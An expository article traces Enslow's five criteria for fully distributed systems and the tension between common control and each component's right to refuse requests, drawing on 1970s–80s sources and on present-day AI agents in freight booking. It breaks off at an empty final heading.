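# Unity of Control and Component Autonomy in Multi-Agent AI Systems

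## What is the conflict between common control and the right to refuse?

A distributed system is a set of computers or programs that exchange messages and work on a common task. In the late 1970s Philip Enslow, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, defined a strict class of distributed system by five criteria, two of which appear to conflict. One set of policies must govern the whole system, but every part may refuse requests from other parts. Engineers first met this problem with small computers and now face it again with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks for a person or an organisation.

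Suppose a manufacturer's agent asks a carrier's agent to collect a load of machine parts on Thursday for delivery to a customer. The carrier's agent finds that every truck in the area is committed and declines, so the manufacturer's agent has to look for another carrier. Do the two agents still form one system under common control, or are they just separate programs belonging to two firms?

Such a refusal is normal in the freight trade. Shippers and brokers can offer a carrier a load through a standard electronic message, the motor carrier load tender. X12's *Response to a Load Tender* describes the standard reply, which either accepts or rejects the load, according to *EDI 990 Response to a Load Tender*, a reference page by the software vendor Stedi. X12's *Response to a Cartage Work Assignment* describes a similar message for cartage carriers, which also allows "either acceptance or decline".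 A carrier that declines in this format is using an option that both firms allowed for beforehand. Refusal is therefore compatible with common rules to some extent, although a shared message format is much less than common control.

The case, with agents on both sides, is slightly ahead of practice. FreightWaves' *Project44 launches AI agent to automate freight procurement* describes an agent for shippers, available from March 2026, that evaluates carriers, negotiates rates and can award the work itself. The carrier J.B. Hunt has agents working on millions of loads, but FreightWaves' *J.B. Hunt works with Overroute to launch freight execution platform* lists their tasks as reading live data, detecting exceptions and helping with customer communications, and does not include deciding which loads to take. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026),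 a study for the Australian government, describes agents that negotiate rates for freight operators such as DHL and Ryder, and adds that the carrier side is largely human for now. Some of those humans may not know they are dealing with an agent. In FreightWaves' *AI booking agent aims to give freight brokers an 'Iron Man suit'*, an executive of the firm that sells the agent says that carriers generally think they are talking to their usual broker.

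### Requests, commands and coupling

Here, a component is any part of a system that can receive a request and act on it, such as a computer, a database, a program or an AI agent. Unlike a command, a request lets the receiver decide whether to act. The same message, such as "collect on Thursday", can be either, depending on the relation between sender and receiver. *Distributed and Decentralized Control in Fully Distributed Processing Systems* (Enslow and Saponas, 1981) calls this relation logical coupling.

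Under tight logical coupling, the receiver must perform whatever service the message specifies, a relationship Enslow and Saponas compare to that of master and slave. Under loose logical coupling, one processor can deliver a request to another but has no authority to force it to act, and the receiver has, at least in theory, "full and autonomous rights to refuse". The receiver's own operating system holds the rules for answering, so the answer can take account of local conditions (the trucks, in the shipment case) that the sender may know nothing about.

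Logical coupling differs from physical coupling, which concerns how data travels. Two processors that share a main memory are tightly coupled physically, because the receiver cannot decline data that is already there. Processors that exchange data over an input/output connection are loosely coupled physically, and both must actively cooperate in a transfer. Enslow and Saponas point out that engineers had built systems with all four combinations of physical and logical coupling. For instance, a large computer of the 1970s might pass its heavy arithmetic to an attached array processor over an input/output connection, and the array processor could not refuse the work. Physical separation therefore does not show that a component is free to refuse. A carrier's agent on another continent could be obliged to take every load, and two agents on one server could be free to turn each other down.

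In the systems that Enslow and Saponas had in mind, a component can accept a message and still refuse the request in it. It can also accept the request after bidding or negotiation. For example, the carrier's agent might offer Friday, or Thursday at a higher rate.

An AI agent arrives at its answer differently from the components of 1981. Reid and colleagues describe it as a language model surrounded by software that runs a loop in which the model plans a step, the software carries it out with a tool, and the result goes back to the model, which plans again. An agent's reply to a request therefore depends partly on what the model produces at that moment and only partly on rules written in advance.

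An orchestrator is an agent or program that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents. According to Reid and colleagues, coding tools already do this when they start several worker agents on sub-tasks in parallel. The designer decides whether a worker may refuse its part. The owner of an agent is the person or organisation that can configure, instruct and stop it and that answers for what it does. The owner need not be the firm that wrote the software. For example, Project44's customers define the authority of their procurement agent, including rate thresholds, eligible carriers and contract terms, so a manufacturer that uses the agent is its owner.

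### A shared goal, common control and common ownership

Enslow and Saponas thought it was generally accepted that a distributed system has some "unity of purpose", meaning that its designers connected the parts to reach an identifiable common goal. It is easy to assume that parts with a common goal are also under common control, and that parts under common control have one owner. Often a system has all three. Logistics Update Africa's *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays* describes a logistics company whose agents prepare price quotes together. For a shipment out of Shanghai, one agent works out which of the city's two ports the customer means, and another checks daily for changes in terminal fees. The agents have one goal and one owner, and presumably the company also sets the rules for all of them.

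But a shared goal can exist without the rest. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the network that carries messages between banks, 13 banks jointly improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns but not customer data, as Reid and colleagues report. The banks must have agreed on terms for this exchange, so they had some common rules. Those terms would cover only a small part of what a bank's computers do, and joining a trial does not give one bank authority over another's systems.

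Amazon's marketplace is nearly the reverse case, because its sellers have different owners and opposed interests but follow the same Amazon rules. Reid and colleagues describe pricing systems that sellers use there to change prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices. This is a weak form of common control, since each seller still chooses its own price within the rules. But control in Enslow's sense consists of policies and does not require a superior who issues orders, so the example fits better than it may seem to.

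Common ownership does not guarantee a common aim or common control unless someone has written rules for the agents. Reid and colleagues allow that the divisions of a single business, or even its teams, may have divergent interests. For example, the sales department's agent may press for an order that the credit department's agent has good reason to block, even though one company owns both.

The manufacturer and the carrier have separate owners. Their goals partly overlap because both gain if the shipment goes ahead, but they differ over the price. Whether they are under common control remains open. Their overlapping interests do not establish it, for the same reason as with the banks, and their separate ownership does not rule it out.

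### Where the problem came from

Saltzer (1977), in *Research Problems of Decentralized Systems with Largely Autonomous Nodes*, approached the question through the falling price of hardware. The cheapest complete computer system cost less than $15,000 in 1977, down from at least $150,000 ten years earlier. Most organisations decide on large purchases at the top and small ones further down, so Saltzer expected lower-level units to buy their own machines and run them for their own purposes. On this view, organisations had shared big computer centres because computers were expensive, not because sharing was the natural way to do their computing.

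Saltzer himself called the analysis somewhat oversimplified. An MIT student, d'Oliveira, examined the conjecture in a thesis. *Distributed Computer Systems* (Svobodova, Liskov and Clark, 1979), which takes up Saltzer's argument, reports that the thesis found strong pressures toward decentralisation, which were sociological and political rather than technical. If that is right, falling prices mainly gave departments the means to get the independence they already wanted. One would then expect a department to refuse some requests even when its computer had spare capacity.

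In Saltzer's example, two departments of one company each run their own computer. They cannot be fully independent, because the output of the production department is the input of inventory control, and higher management wants reports from both. Saltzer concluded that the computers would have to be nodes in a loose confederacy, and that the technical problem was to make communication coherent among nodes under separate administration. He described autonomy as "a force producing incoherence" because operating schedules, concern for security, software versions and even the choice of machine would vary from node to node. A node might also leave the network for a while and work alone before reconnecting.

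Saltzer thought the nodes of a confederacy needed some common standards, but he left open how many. At one extreme, a company could standardise only the voltages on its communication lines. At the other, software could present all the machines to the user as one database without visible boundaries. Saltzer ruled this out because the nodes would in effect lose their separate identity. Networks such as the ARPANET, the American research network of the time, delivered a stream of bits from one node to another and mostly left each pair of nodes to arrange what the bits meant. He thought a confederacy needed at least that much in common. The freight industry's load tender and its reply fall between the ARPANET and the single database, because they fix what a message means but leave the decision to each firm.

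Saltzer counted refusal among the unsolved parts of this problem. He wanted a way for a node to "gracefully defer, queue, or refuse requests" when it was overloaded or out of operation. He asked when a node could disconnect without disrupting its own work or that of others, and how it could withhold information without doing damage. He also asked which requests an overloaded node could put off without causing deadlock, in which several nodes wait for one another and none can continue. He could point only to early work on an experimental network at the University of California, Irvine, for answers, and he thought that work needed extending.

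He did give an example of how a system might handle a missing reply. A company wants to know how many people it employs, but each department keeps its own count and one department's computer is down. Last month's figure would probably be close enough, but programmers had no established way to request or return an approximate answer. Old information is less useful for arranging a shipment, which needs a truck that is available this week.

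Svobodova and colleagues distinguished two kinds of autonomy. Operational autonomy means that a node can keep working, at least partly, while disconnected from the rest of the system. Administrative autonomy means that the node's owner keeps some control over its use even while it takes part in joint work. They considered administrative autonomy the broader and less understood of the two, and they gave practical examples of it instead of a formal definition. Enslow and Saponas cite later work from MIT, Clark and Svobodova's *Design of Distributed Systems Supporting Local Autonomy*, along with Enslow's 1978 article, for their own term "cooperative autonomy".

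In one example, a node that has joined a common application may no longer be free to refuse a request because it would rather do local work or shut down for maintenance. Control of the node is decentralised, so nobody can physically enforce this duty in a crisis, and Svobodova and colleagues looked instead to means outside the system, such as the law. A node can therefore lose the right to refuse but keep the power to do so. A contract can take away the carrier's right to decline the manufacturer's loads, but the carrier's agent can still decline them. The manufacturer may then have a claim for damages, but its machine parts will still be on the loading dock on Thursday.

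Reid and colleagues observe that the technological barrier is now low enough for anyone to deploy AI agents, as Saltzer expected of small computers. As a firm's suppliers and customers deploy agents, its own agents will increasingly deal with ones it does not own, though in mid-2026 few organisations were deliberately connecting agents even internally. Saltzer's two departments shared a management that could settle a dispute, whereas a manufacturer and a carrier have only their contract and the courts.

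## Which criteria define a distributed system?

The manufacturer and the carrier exchange messages and follow some common rules, so one could loosely call their computers a distributed system. Whether the name fits depends on the definition, which engineers had not agreed on in the late 1970s. At a June 1977 meeting in Fredericksburg, Virginia, on the US Navy's plans for distributed computing, the 128 participants disagreed about what the term meant. *Navy Distributed Computer Systems Workshop* (Warner and Dejka, 1978) lists this disagreement among the main obstacles to Navy standards.

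According to Warner and Dejka's summary, Enslow complained at the workshop that people, especially salespeople, used "distributed processing" in so many senses that the term had become meaningless. Enslow and Saponas later compiled the benefits that sales literature claimed for distributed systems, such as fast response, high availability and easy expansion. Vendors had promised much the same benefits from several earlier technologies, which had failed to provide them.

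Enslow's remedy was a strict definition, which he first drew up in 1976. Enslow (1978) argued in the magazine *Computer* that the usual phrases had become clichés. That year he added the word "fully" to distinguish his class from the many other systems that people called distributed. By 1981 Georgia Tech had about 30 research projects on fully distributed processing systems. According to the project record *Research on Fully Distributed Data Processing Systems* (Georgia Institute of Technology, 1979), the Office of Naval Research committed about $1.1 million to this work from September 1979, and the institute added $250,000.

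### The five criteria

Enslow and Saponas list five criteria for a distributed system: multiple resources, component interconnection, unity of control, system transparency and cooperative autonomy. A system must meet all five to count as fully distributed.

The multiple-resources criterion requires a system to have several processors, databases or other resources that it can assign freely, and for short periods, to whatever task comes up. These resources need not be identical, but they must be able to provide the same services. The system's purpose determines which resources it needs more than one of. An air traffic control system, for example, needs several air traffic control processors and display terminals. If a component fails, the system must reassign the work within a "short" time without disturbing unaffected components. The criterion excludes systems in which every machine has one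 fixed job. A ship with one computer for radar and another for navigation would not meet it, however much data the two exchanged. Enslow and Saponas included the criterion because extra resources let a system do more work and keep working after a failure.

Component interconnection means that the components communicate over a network and are loosely coupled physically. They may sit on a single chip or in different countries. The criterion excludes shared main memory and any transfer that one component controls as the other's master. Enslow and Saponas acknowledge that messages require extra processing, but accept this because a message-based system is more reliable and easier to extend, whereas a shared memory is a single piece of hardware on which everything depends.

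Under unity of control, one set of policies governs the operation and use of all the system's resources. Each processor keeps its own local operating system. The "high-level operating system" that Enslow and Saponas place above these is a set of policies, not a central program. An ordinary computer network does not meet this criterion, because cooperation among its machines is voluntary. Enslow and Saponas included the criterion because a system gains nothing from distribution unless its autonomous components work towards its overall objectives. The 1977 version was vaguer and required only "some type of overall operating system".

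With system transparency, users request a service by name and need not know which machine provides it or how many copies exist. The same request may go to different servers at different times. A shipper, for example, would ask for a truck on Thursday rather than a particular carrier's truck. The criterion excludes networks in which users must first pick a computer, though users who know the system well may still name a server. The aim is to let people use the system as a whole. In 1977, Enslow also argued for transparency because he thought that addressing a particular processor would create a master-slave relationship.

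Finally, cooperative autonomy gives each resource full control over which requests it serves and what it does next, within the common policies. It rules out any master-slave relationship. Enslow and Saponas call it "perhaps the most important" characteristic of a fully distributed system, and also the most distinguishing. They had studied earlier parallel computers and blamed those machines' weaknesses on central decision-making and central records of the system's state. Processors often sat idle waiting for work, and the failure of one major component could stop the whole machine. Very loose coupling was meant to fix both problems.

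In 1977 Enslow said that a refusal could lead to bidding "and, perhaps, preemption". Preemption normally means interrupting a job to make room for a more urgent one, so a component that refused a request might still have had to interrupt its own work for it. The 1981 criteria do not mention preemption.

Enslow and Saponas say they derived the other criteria by asking what autonomous components need. The connection is fairly clear for multiple resources and transparency. If one component may refuse a request, the system needs another that can do the same work, and it helps if the user has not asked for a specific one. Unity of control is harder to derive, because common policies limit the components' autonomy.

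### Three axes and a cluster

Some definitions of the period required only that one part of a system be distributed, whether its hardware, its control or its data. Enslow and Saponas treat these as three axes and require a system to pass a threshold on each. The hardware axis runs from a single central processor to multiple processors. The data axis runs from a single stored copy to partitioned databases with no master file or directory. On the control axis, a fully distributed system should have both distributed control, in which control programs run on several machines, and decentralised control, in which control decisions are made independently in several places.

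They consider the thresholds reasonably well defined, but locate them by example and offer no unit of measurement. They reject a fourth axis for processing, arguing that nobody can spread processing over several places without also spreading the hardware.

In 1977, Enslow told the Navy workshop that the Bank of America ran a system that met his definition and that its distributed database was "not essential to the definition". Four years later, the data axis narrowed the class by requiring the data to be physically distributed too.

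These criteria are strict enough to exclude an ordinary computing cluster. Suppose a hundred similar servers share a network, and a single scheduler program keeps the queue of jobs and sends each job to a free server. The cluster has multiple resources, its servers communicate by messages, and it is transparent because users do not choose a server. It also has unity of control, since the same rules apply to every job, although Enslow and Saponas wanted policies to be tied as little as possible to any one component. But the cluster lacks cooperative autonomy because its servers run whatever the scheduler sends them, and it falls short on the control axis because one program makes all the decisions. An error message from a server with a full disk would hardly count as a refusal, since the server has no rules of its own for choosing work.

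The Cambridge Model Distributed System at the University of Cambridge had roughly this structure. Roger Needham described it at a workshop in December 1980. According to Liskov's *Report on the Workshop on Fundamental Issues in Distributed Computing*, a ring network connected the system's processors, and a resource manager allocated individual machines to users.

Enslow and Saponas excluded central schedulers for practical reasons. The machine that runs the scheduler can become a bottleneck, and the system depends on it. Its information about the other machines is also out of date, because messages take time to arrive. They concede that designers can protect a central controller against failure, but object that the known methods assume that failures are very rare and that users can tolerate a fairly long interruption. Both assumptions may be reasonable for many clusters.

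### Rival definitions

Like Enslow, Svobodova and colleagues at MIT started from autonomy. They describe a distributed system loosely as a collection of highly autonomous nodes that cooperate in a way that gives the image of a coherent system. The autonomy requirement excludes most multiprocessors, as it does in Enslow's definition. But where Enslow asked for common policies, the MIT group asked for coherence at three levels. At the lowest level, network protocols had to carry data between nodes. Above that, they proposed a programming system that would let programs on different nodes exchange meaningful objects, such as orders or accounts, instead of strings of bits. At the highest level, the parts of each application had to fit together.

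Svobodova and colleagues thought that the programming system added no new constraints on a node's autonomy. It would only take over some constraints that the application imposed anyway, so that programmers no longer had to deal with them. A node could still choose its own hardware, run local software and name its own objects. The claim is plausible because a node had to support only the protocols for messages between nodes, not the full programming language. Svobodova and colleagues also admitted that some applications suppress local autonomy completely.

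The MIT group had less faith in transparency. Organisations often have political reasons for where they keep information, so Svobodova and colleagues wanted application developers to see and control where it is kept. Clark and Svobodova gave every piece of information exactly one home node, which controls all copies and may encrypt them. A program can always determine whether it is using the original or a copy, and if the home node fails, the original is temporarily unavailable. The disagreement with Enslow is partly about who needs to know where information is kept, since an MIT application could still hide locations from its end users. Even so, the MIT work shows that one can take autonomy as the basic principle without adopting all of Enslow's criteria.

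Autonomy also differs from independence. *Autonomy, Local Autonomy, and Coherence in Naming in Distributed Computer Systems* illustrates this with ancient Athens, which became independent when the Spartans left but autonomous only when it began to govern itself. A computer unplugged from the network is independent in this sense. Enslow's criterion requires self-government, meaning that a component decides for itself which requests it serves while it remains part of the system.

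Other researchers classified systems by their structure. At the Navy workshop, E. Douglas Jensen of Honeywell presented a scheme with ten types, such as the loop, the star and the shared bus, which differ in how processors are wired together and how messages travel between them. The same wires can carry commands or requests, so the scheme cannot show whether a component may refuse. Jensen later turned to how systems make decisions. *A New Taxonomy for Distributed Computer Systems Based Upon Operating System Structure* (Foudriat, 1985) quotes him as mainly interested in systems where a group of peers makes each global decision through "negotiation, compromise and consensus".

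Foudriat, who worked at NASA, doubted that joint decisions were necessary. He argued that a system must sometimes act quickly on poor information, and that committees often get nothing done. He instead classified systems by their indivisible operations, which either finish completely or have no effect. In a computer network, the operating system guarantees such operations within each machine and for communication between machines. In what he called a network computer, it also guarantees them for information spread over several machines.

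Foudriat went too far in regarding the network computer, Jensen's decentralised computer and Enslow's fully distributed system as the same thing from the user's point of view. He took the network computer from an earlier classification with three classes: computer networks, with local control and autonomous nodes; multiprocessors, with global control and no node autonomy; and network computers, with a mixture of local and global control and "shared autonomy". Shared autonomy may well be less than the full control over requests that Enslow demanded. Indivisible operations across machines can reduce it further. According to Liskov, Clark objected at the 1980 workshop that a machine taking part in such an operation gives up control at least for a moment.

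Others did adopt Enslow's own combination of criteria. AGARD (1981), NATO's advisory group for aerospace research, described distributed processing in nearly the same terms, with high-level software that unifies and controls components operating with "cooperative autonomy."

In September 1988, SIGOPS, the operating systems group of the Association for Computing Machinery, held a workshop in Cambridge on this conflict, titled "Autonomy or Interdependence in Distributed Systems". Schroeder, in *Autonomy or interdependence in distributed systems*, took the view of a workstation user. People want their own machines so that they can set the schedule and be sure of having a computer at two o'clock on a Monday morning. But they also have to maintain the machines, which he considered very unpleasant. A site can hire one manager to look after all the workstations if their hardware and software are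 fairly standard. Schroeder pointed out that this reduces autonomy even if every machine runs alone, so machines can be under common control without working together.

*Autonomy or Interdependence in Distributed Systems?* (Berners-Lee, 1988) describes how experiments were built at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Teams from around the world built parts of the experiments at their own institutes, then connected them to existing systems at CERN. Nobody designed the whole from the top down, which traditional software engineers would have regarded as a disaster. Berners-Lee argued that projects beyond a certain size cannot be designed from the top down. He expected the same difficulty wherever people combined systems from more than one vendor.

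An open system here is one that allows previously independent systems to be linked. Berners-Lee concluded that such openness rules out global management, in which each program refers its problems to a single manager. Since complete autonomy was often impractical too, he proposed delegation. A program that needs a service first consults its own tables. If they do not provide an answer, it passes the request to a manager that has accepted responsibility for cases of that kind, and this manager may pass it on again. Different requests can go to different managers, so the system need not form a hierarchy. In 1988, CERN's existing programs used local tables, and the new manager was still being specified.

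The argument does not directly refute unity of control, because Enslow's criterion requires common policies but no global manager, and delegation works only if the systems follow some common rules. But Berners-Lee identifies a practical difficulty, which is that someone must have the authority to impose one set of policies on existing systems. At CERN, the teams continually negotiated their interfaces instead.

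The table compares these positions. "Not required" means that a system can belong to the class without the property, though it may have it.

| Definition or classification | Unified control | Component autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed system in the general sense, Enslow and Saponas | Not required; a common goal is enough | Not required |
| Fully distributed system, Enslow and Saponas | Required, as common policies | Required |
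| Distributed processing system, AGARD | Required, through high-level software | Required |
| Autonomous nodes with coherent communication, Svobodova and colleagues | Not required | Required |
| Home nodes with local control, Clark and Svobodova | Not required; common protocols are enough | Required |
| Jensen's ten types, in Warner and Dejka | Not required | Not required |
| Network computer, Foudriat | Required, partly local and partly global | Required in a shared form |
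| Open system with delegation, Berners-Lee | Global management ruled out | Required, but systems may delegate |

Only two sources, Enslow and Saponas and AGARD, clearly require both unity of control and component autonomy, and AGARD's wording is so similar to Enslow and Saponas's that it can hardly count as independent support. Foudriat's network computer comes close.

### Did such systems exist?

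Evidence from the period largely supports the objection that Enslow's five joint conditions describe a design ideal and not the systems that people actually call distributed. EDP Analyzer (1978), a trade publication, reported on a division of Ford that used minicomputers for industrial control. The minicomputers also sent attendance and test data to a central computer at each plant, which updated the files. This arrangement does not meet Enslow's definition because the minicomputers have dedicated functions.

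The systems in use that speakers presented in 1980 did not fit the criteria much better. IBM's transaction system CICS could pass a request from one computer to another, but each object and its operations had to be on a single node, so it lacked interchangeable resources. Jim Gray, who described CICS, remarked that most of its networks had only one node. Files in Tandem's Encompass system could be spread over a network, but their names contained a home location, which conflicts with transparency. In 1985, Foudriat still found no true network computers available and had to rely on two research projects, CLOUDS at Georgia Tech and Jensen's ARCHONS.

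The Bank of America system is the main evidence on the other side. Warner and Dejka report Enslow's claim that one of its minicomputers could be disconnected without changing the software on the others, and that only the functions that depended on that machine's database would be lost. This is good evidence of fault tolerance, but it does not show that a minicomputer could refuse a request. The lost functions also suggest that the bank did not keep a spare copy of everything.

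Enslow and Saponas would probably accept much of the objection. They called any system distributed "to some degree" once it had moved away from a single processor with central control and a single copy of the data. They wanted a stricter class because they believed a system had to give up central control to deliver the advertised benefits. They wanted a separate name for it because listeners kept confusing their proposal with systems that looked similar, and some of the most important differences were subtle.

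Enslow and Saponas had only predicted these benefits, however. In 1981 they were still working out the detailed design of the hardware and software and had not yet evaluated their models of control. The cluster with one scheduler is therefore not a poor design just because it falls outside the class. Its owner gives up the fault tolerance and easy growth that Enslow and Saponas expected from autonomous components, but gets servers that carry out the scheduler's instructions.

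## How can components that may refuse be under common control?

A scheduler can control a cluster by giving orders if the servers run whatever it sends them. If the servers may decline, it is less obvious what control could consist of. For Enslow and Saponas, it consists of rules that all components share. Every component applies "a common set of criteria" when it accepts, negotiates or rejects a request. They rely on these criteria to keep autonomous components from sliding into anarchy.

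A roundabout works similarly. Nobody directs the cars, and each driver decides when to enter, but all the drivers follow the same rule about who gives way. They can make different decisions at the same moment because the rule depends on whether a car is coming where they are. A rule such as "accept if you have room" can likewise lead one machine to accept and the next to refuse. The manufacturer and the carrier could share a rule that a carrier takes a load if it has a free truck within 50 kilometres, and the carrier would still be the one to check for a truck.

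In the Georgia Tech design, the rules are built into a network operating system that sits above each machine's local one and deals with the other machines. Sharp (1982), in *Work Distribution in a Fully Distributed Processing System*, a thesis from the same programme, explains that part of this upper layer runs independently at every node but follows the global policies. Designers can write both layers from scratch, but according to Enslow and Saponas they usually prefer to put the upper one on top of the machines' existing operating systems because this costs less to develop. Someone still needs the authority to install the upper layer everywhere, the difficulty Berners-Lee met at CERN.

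### Distributed and decentralised control

Distributed control runs on several machines, but it is decentralised only if several of them also decide independently. Suppose the owner of the cluster puts a small program on every server to start jobs and report on them, but the scheduler still chooses the server for each job. Control now runs on a hundred and one machines and is as centralised as before.

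ARAMIS, a system that Cabanel and colleagues presented in 1979, is harder to classify. Its manager programs form a ring, and each keeps a complete table of the system's resources. A token travels round the ring, and only the manager that holds it may allocate or release resources. Each manager decides about the requests it receives, so several managers make decisions, but no two can allocate at the same time. Its designers called the method decentralised, and Enslow and Saponas call it a simplified approach.

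They contrast it with XFDPS.1, the first of their own three control models. This model divides the files into separate sets, each with its own manager, so that several managers can allocate files at once. This requires more communication, because XFDPS.1 has to query the managers of all the file sets and wait for their replies, whereas an ARAMIS manager can look up a file in its own table.

The arguments that a central controller is a bottleneck and a single point of failure are straightforward. The argument from stale information needs more care, because decentralised control does not make information travel faster. Enslow and Saponas themselves insist that the processes in a fully distributed system will not have a consistent view of its state. A node that picks a server from an old status report can make the same mistake as a central scheduler working from equally old information.

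A server under tight logical coupling has to take the work even if it has filled up by the time the request arrives. An autonomous server compares the request with its current load and can decline, so the only component with up-to-date information about that load makes the final decision. Designers could give a central scheduler some of the same protection by letting servers report that they are full, so that the scheduler can try another. But this gives servers a limited right to refuse, and the scheduler no longer makes the final decision.

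Autonomy also makes information less reliable, because each processor decides how to reply to an inquiry and its state may change as soon as it replies. Enslow and Saponas therefore want control programs to request only the information they need and to carry on when a reply is missing or wrong. A program that requests a resource must also be able to handle a refusal.

### One work request, step by step

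In one of Enslow and Saponas's small examples, a user at node 1 asks the system to run A, a file of commands. A calls a program, b, which is stored on node 2. Program b needs a program c on node 3 and a data file x on node 4, and c reads a data file y, also on node 3.

The control software on node 1 first finds out what the request requires. It starts a task graph, which records the tasks, the links between them and the node responsible for each. After locating b, it enters node 2 as responsible for b, but with a question mark, because node 2 has not agreed yet and may refuse. Once node 2 accepts, the software looks for what b needs and enters nodes 3 and 4 for c and x, again with question marks. When these nodes accept too, the graph is complete.

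This works in advance only if the software can determine which files each program needs. For some programs, it can determine this only while they are running. The software must then negotiate in the middle of the job, and its earlier choice of nodes may turn out to be poor.

Besides locating the resources, the software has to find out whether they are free. A resource such as a file can be available, reserved or assigned. A reservation keeps other users away while the requester puts together its allocation. It normally expires after a set time, so that a requester that crashes doesn't block the resource indefinitely. Processors and communication lines can serve several users at once and rarely run out completely, so a rough estimate of their load is enough.

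The software then proposes an allocation and asks the resources to confirm it. If they do not, it can gather information again in case something has become free, tell the user that the system cannot do the work, or ask again, offering to "pay more". Enslow and Saponas call this last option bidding to a higher level, but they do not say what the payment would be. If the resources confirm, the tasks start. The software monitors them, handles any further requests they make, and closes the files and informs the user when they finish.

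Enslow and Saponas name only two reasonable grounds on which a node may refuse to take responsibility for a task. The node may lack the resources, for example because its queue is full, or it may not be functioning. A broken node does not choose to refuse, so a lack of resources is the only ground left for a real refusal. This is much narrower than the full and autonomous right to refuse with which they introduced loose coupling, because it does not cover a department that would rather keep its machine for its own work.

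They also consider what the system should do after a refusal. It can keep trying and eventually abandon the work request, or work out a new distribution that takes the refusal into account. All three of their models abandon the request after repeated attempts. That is a strange choice for a design that requires several resources to be able to provide the same service. If node 2 keeps declining b and node 5 has a copy, a new distribution would serve the user better.

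A node can also fail after it has accepted its part. Work finished at other nodes may still be usable, but a recovery program has to find it and link it to whichever node takes over. If each node keeps only its own part of the task graph, the loss of node 2 also destroys the record of how c and x fitted into b. Two of the examples therefore add complete copies of the graph, one at node 1 only and the other at every node involved. The extra copies take up space, and the nodes have to keep them up to date.

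### Two nodes and a request for five units

One policy can lead to different answers. Suppose a node has a capacity of 10 units and 7 are in use when it receives a request for 5. The common policy requires a node to accept a request that fits, and otherwise to offer either as much as it can provide now or the full amount later. This request doesn't fit, so the node offers 3 units now or 5 later. If the requester wants neither, the node refuses.

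The node has 3 units free, so it offers 3 now or 5 later. The requester cannot wait or split its work, so it asks a second node of the same size, which has 4 units in use and 6 free. The second node accepts and then has 9 in use. Neither node has received an order. They gave different answers because their loads differed.

The requester might have tried the first node because an old report showed only 4 units in use there. The node's answer would then have corrected the mistake with a few extra messages. Or the requester might have reserved 5 units at the second node while considering the first node's offer. With 4 units in use and 5 reserved, the second node would have had to refuse a request for 3, although 6 of its units were idle. A short time limit on reservations keeps this waste small.

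The policy also guarantees that a request will succeed if total use is low enough. If units come in whole numbers and reserved units count as used, a request for 5 fails only when each node has at least 6 in use, which makes at least 12 in total. In the example the total is 7 + 4 = 11, so one node must have room. With n such nodes, the request will succeed if fewer than 6n units are in use. This guarantee depends on the rule that a node may not refuse work that fits, since otherwise both nodes could refuse the request even when idle.

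Web services now routinely reject some requests immediately when they receive more than they can process, a practice called load shedding. Accepting them all would slow every response until users gave up. The standard HTTP reply is status code 503, and the server can include a time after which the client should try again. A reply with a retry time resembles the offer of 5 units later, except that the server does not guarantee it will have capacity when the client returns.

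The rules must also cover the clients. If every rejected client retried immediately, the server would stay overloaded, so engineers commonly program clients to wait longer after each failure. A service with one owner can keep rejecting requests without any loss of control, because the owner chose the rules for rejecting them.

### The contract net

In the Georgia Tech models, the requester looks for a suitable node and asks it to do the work. Under the contract net protocol, which Reid Smith published in 1979 and 1980, nodes apply for the work instead. Enslow and Saponas call the protocol CNET. A node with a task to assign acts as the task's manager, and the node that gets the task becomes the contractor.

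The manager begins by sending an announcement that briefly describes the task and specifies the conditions a node must meet to be eligible, the form a bid should take and when the announcement expires. If the manager has not identified any nodes that could do the work, it broadcasts the announcement to all of them. If it has identified a suitable group or a single suitable node, it can send the announcement only to that group or node. It can identify such nodes because idle nodes broadcast that they are available.

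Nodes may bid for the task. The manager compares the bids and awards the contract to one bidder. The contractor may divide the task and announce the parts in the same way, becoming the manager of those contracts. It sends its own manager interim reports on partial results and a final report when it finishes.

A node refuses a task by not bidding. In the capacity example, the manager would announce a task for nodes with at least 5 free units. The node with 3 free would not bid, and the node with 6 free would bid and get the contract. Nodes therefore don't have to send refusals or justify them. But the manager cannot tell whether a node that didn't bid was full, unwilling or broken, or never received the announcement. If no node bids, the manager cannot tell whether to wait, relax the conditions or look for a fault. A node that could do part of the work can offer to do so only if the bid format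 allows it.

Bids are binding, so the manager can be sure the node it chooses will take the task. A node must therefore reserve the resources for a task from the time it bids until the manager decides. Enslow and Saponas accordingly classify CNET as a system that locks resources before it distributes the work. The node with 6 free units can safely bid for only one 5-unit task at a time. If it loses, those 5 units have sat idle while it waited for the decision.

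A node can thus refuse a task only until it bids on it. As Enslow and Saponas describe it, the manager then has complete authority over the contractor and can terminate the contract at any time, which also ends all the subcontracts. They mention no right for the contractor to withdraw. The nodes are loosely coupled before the bid and become tightly coupled for the duration of the contract.

Sharp's wording of the ban on master-slave relationships leaves room for this, because it says loose logical coupling rules out "fixed" relationships of that kind. A contractor enters the relationship by its own bid, the contract ends when the task does, and the contractor may be the manager next time. The array processor of the 1970s had a fixed role and could never refuse the arithmetic it was given.

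### Simulations at Georgia Tech

The Georgia Tech group planned to test its control models by simulation. According to an April 1980 progress report included in Georgia Tech's *Foundations of Deterministic Scheduling of Programs for Parallel Execution*, the simulator's overall design was complete and its detailed design nearly complete. By June 1981 Enslow and Saponas had drawn up a tentative list of criteria for comparing the models, including response time, bottlenecks, the amount of communication and how much finished work a system could recover after a failure.

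Sharp did obtain results on the narrower question of which node should get which piece of work. He simulated networks of identical processors and compared three algorithms. One tried to minimize communication between nodes, another tried to balance the load on the processors, and the third combined these aims. In one set of experiments, he used three kinds of work request and two levels of file duplication on three networks: a one-way ring, a fully connected network and a shared bus. In a second set, he varied the speed of the links.

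The algorithm that minimised communication gave the shortest average response times under the conditions Sharp tested. It did especially well with slow links, on the shared bus and when the system held several copies of the files. The result fits the general picture of a loosely coupled system, in which sending messages takes substantial resources. He did not set out to test bidding, but the result also suggests some caution about the contract net, because a manager that broadcasts every task to every node adds traffic.

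His experiments compared algorithms for distributing work within a fully distributed system, so they do not show whether common policies work better than a central scheduler. He also did not vary how often nodes refuse, and he did not study reliability, although fault tolerance was one of the main benefits that Enslow and Saponas expected from autonomy. Their case for decentralised control therefore still rested mainly on argument and the record of earlier machines.

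### Promises about one's own behaviour

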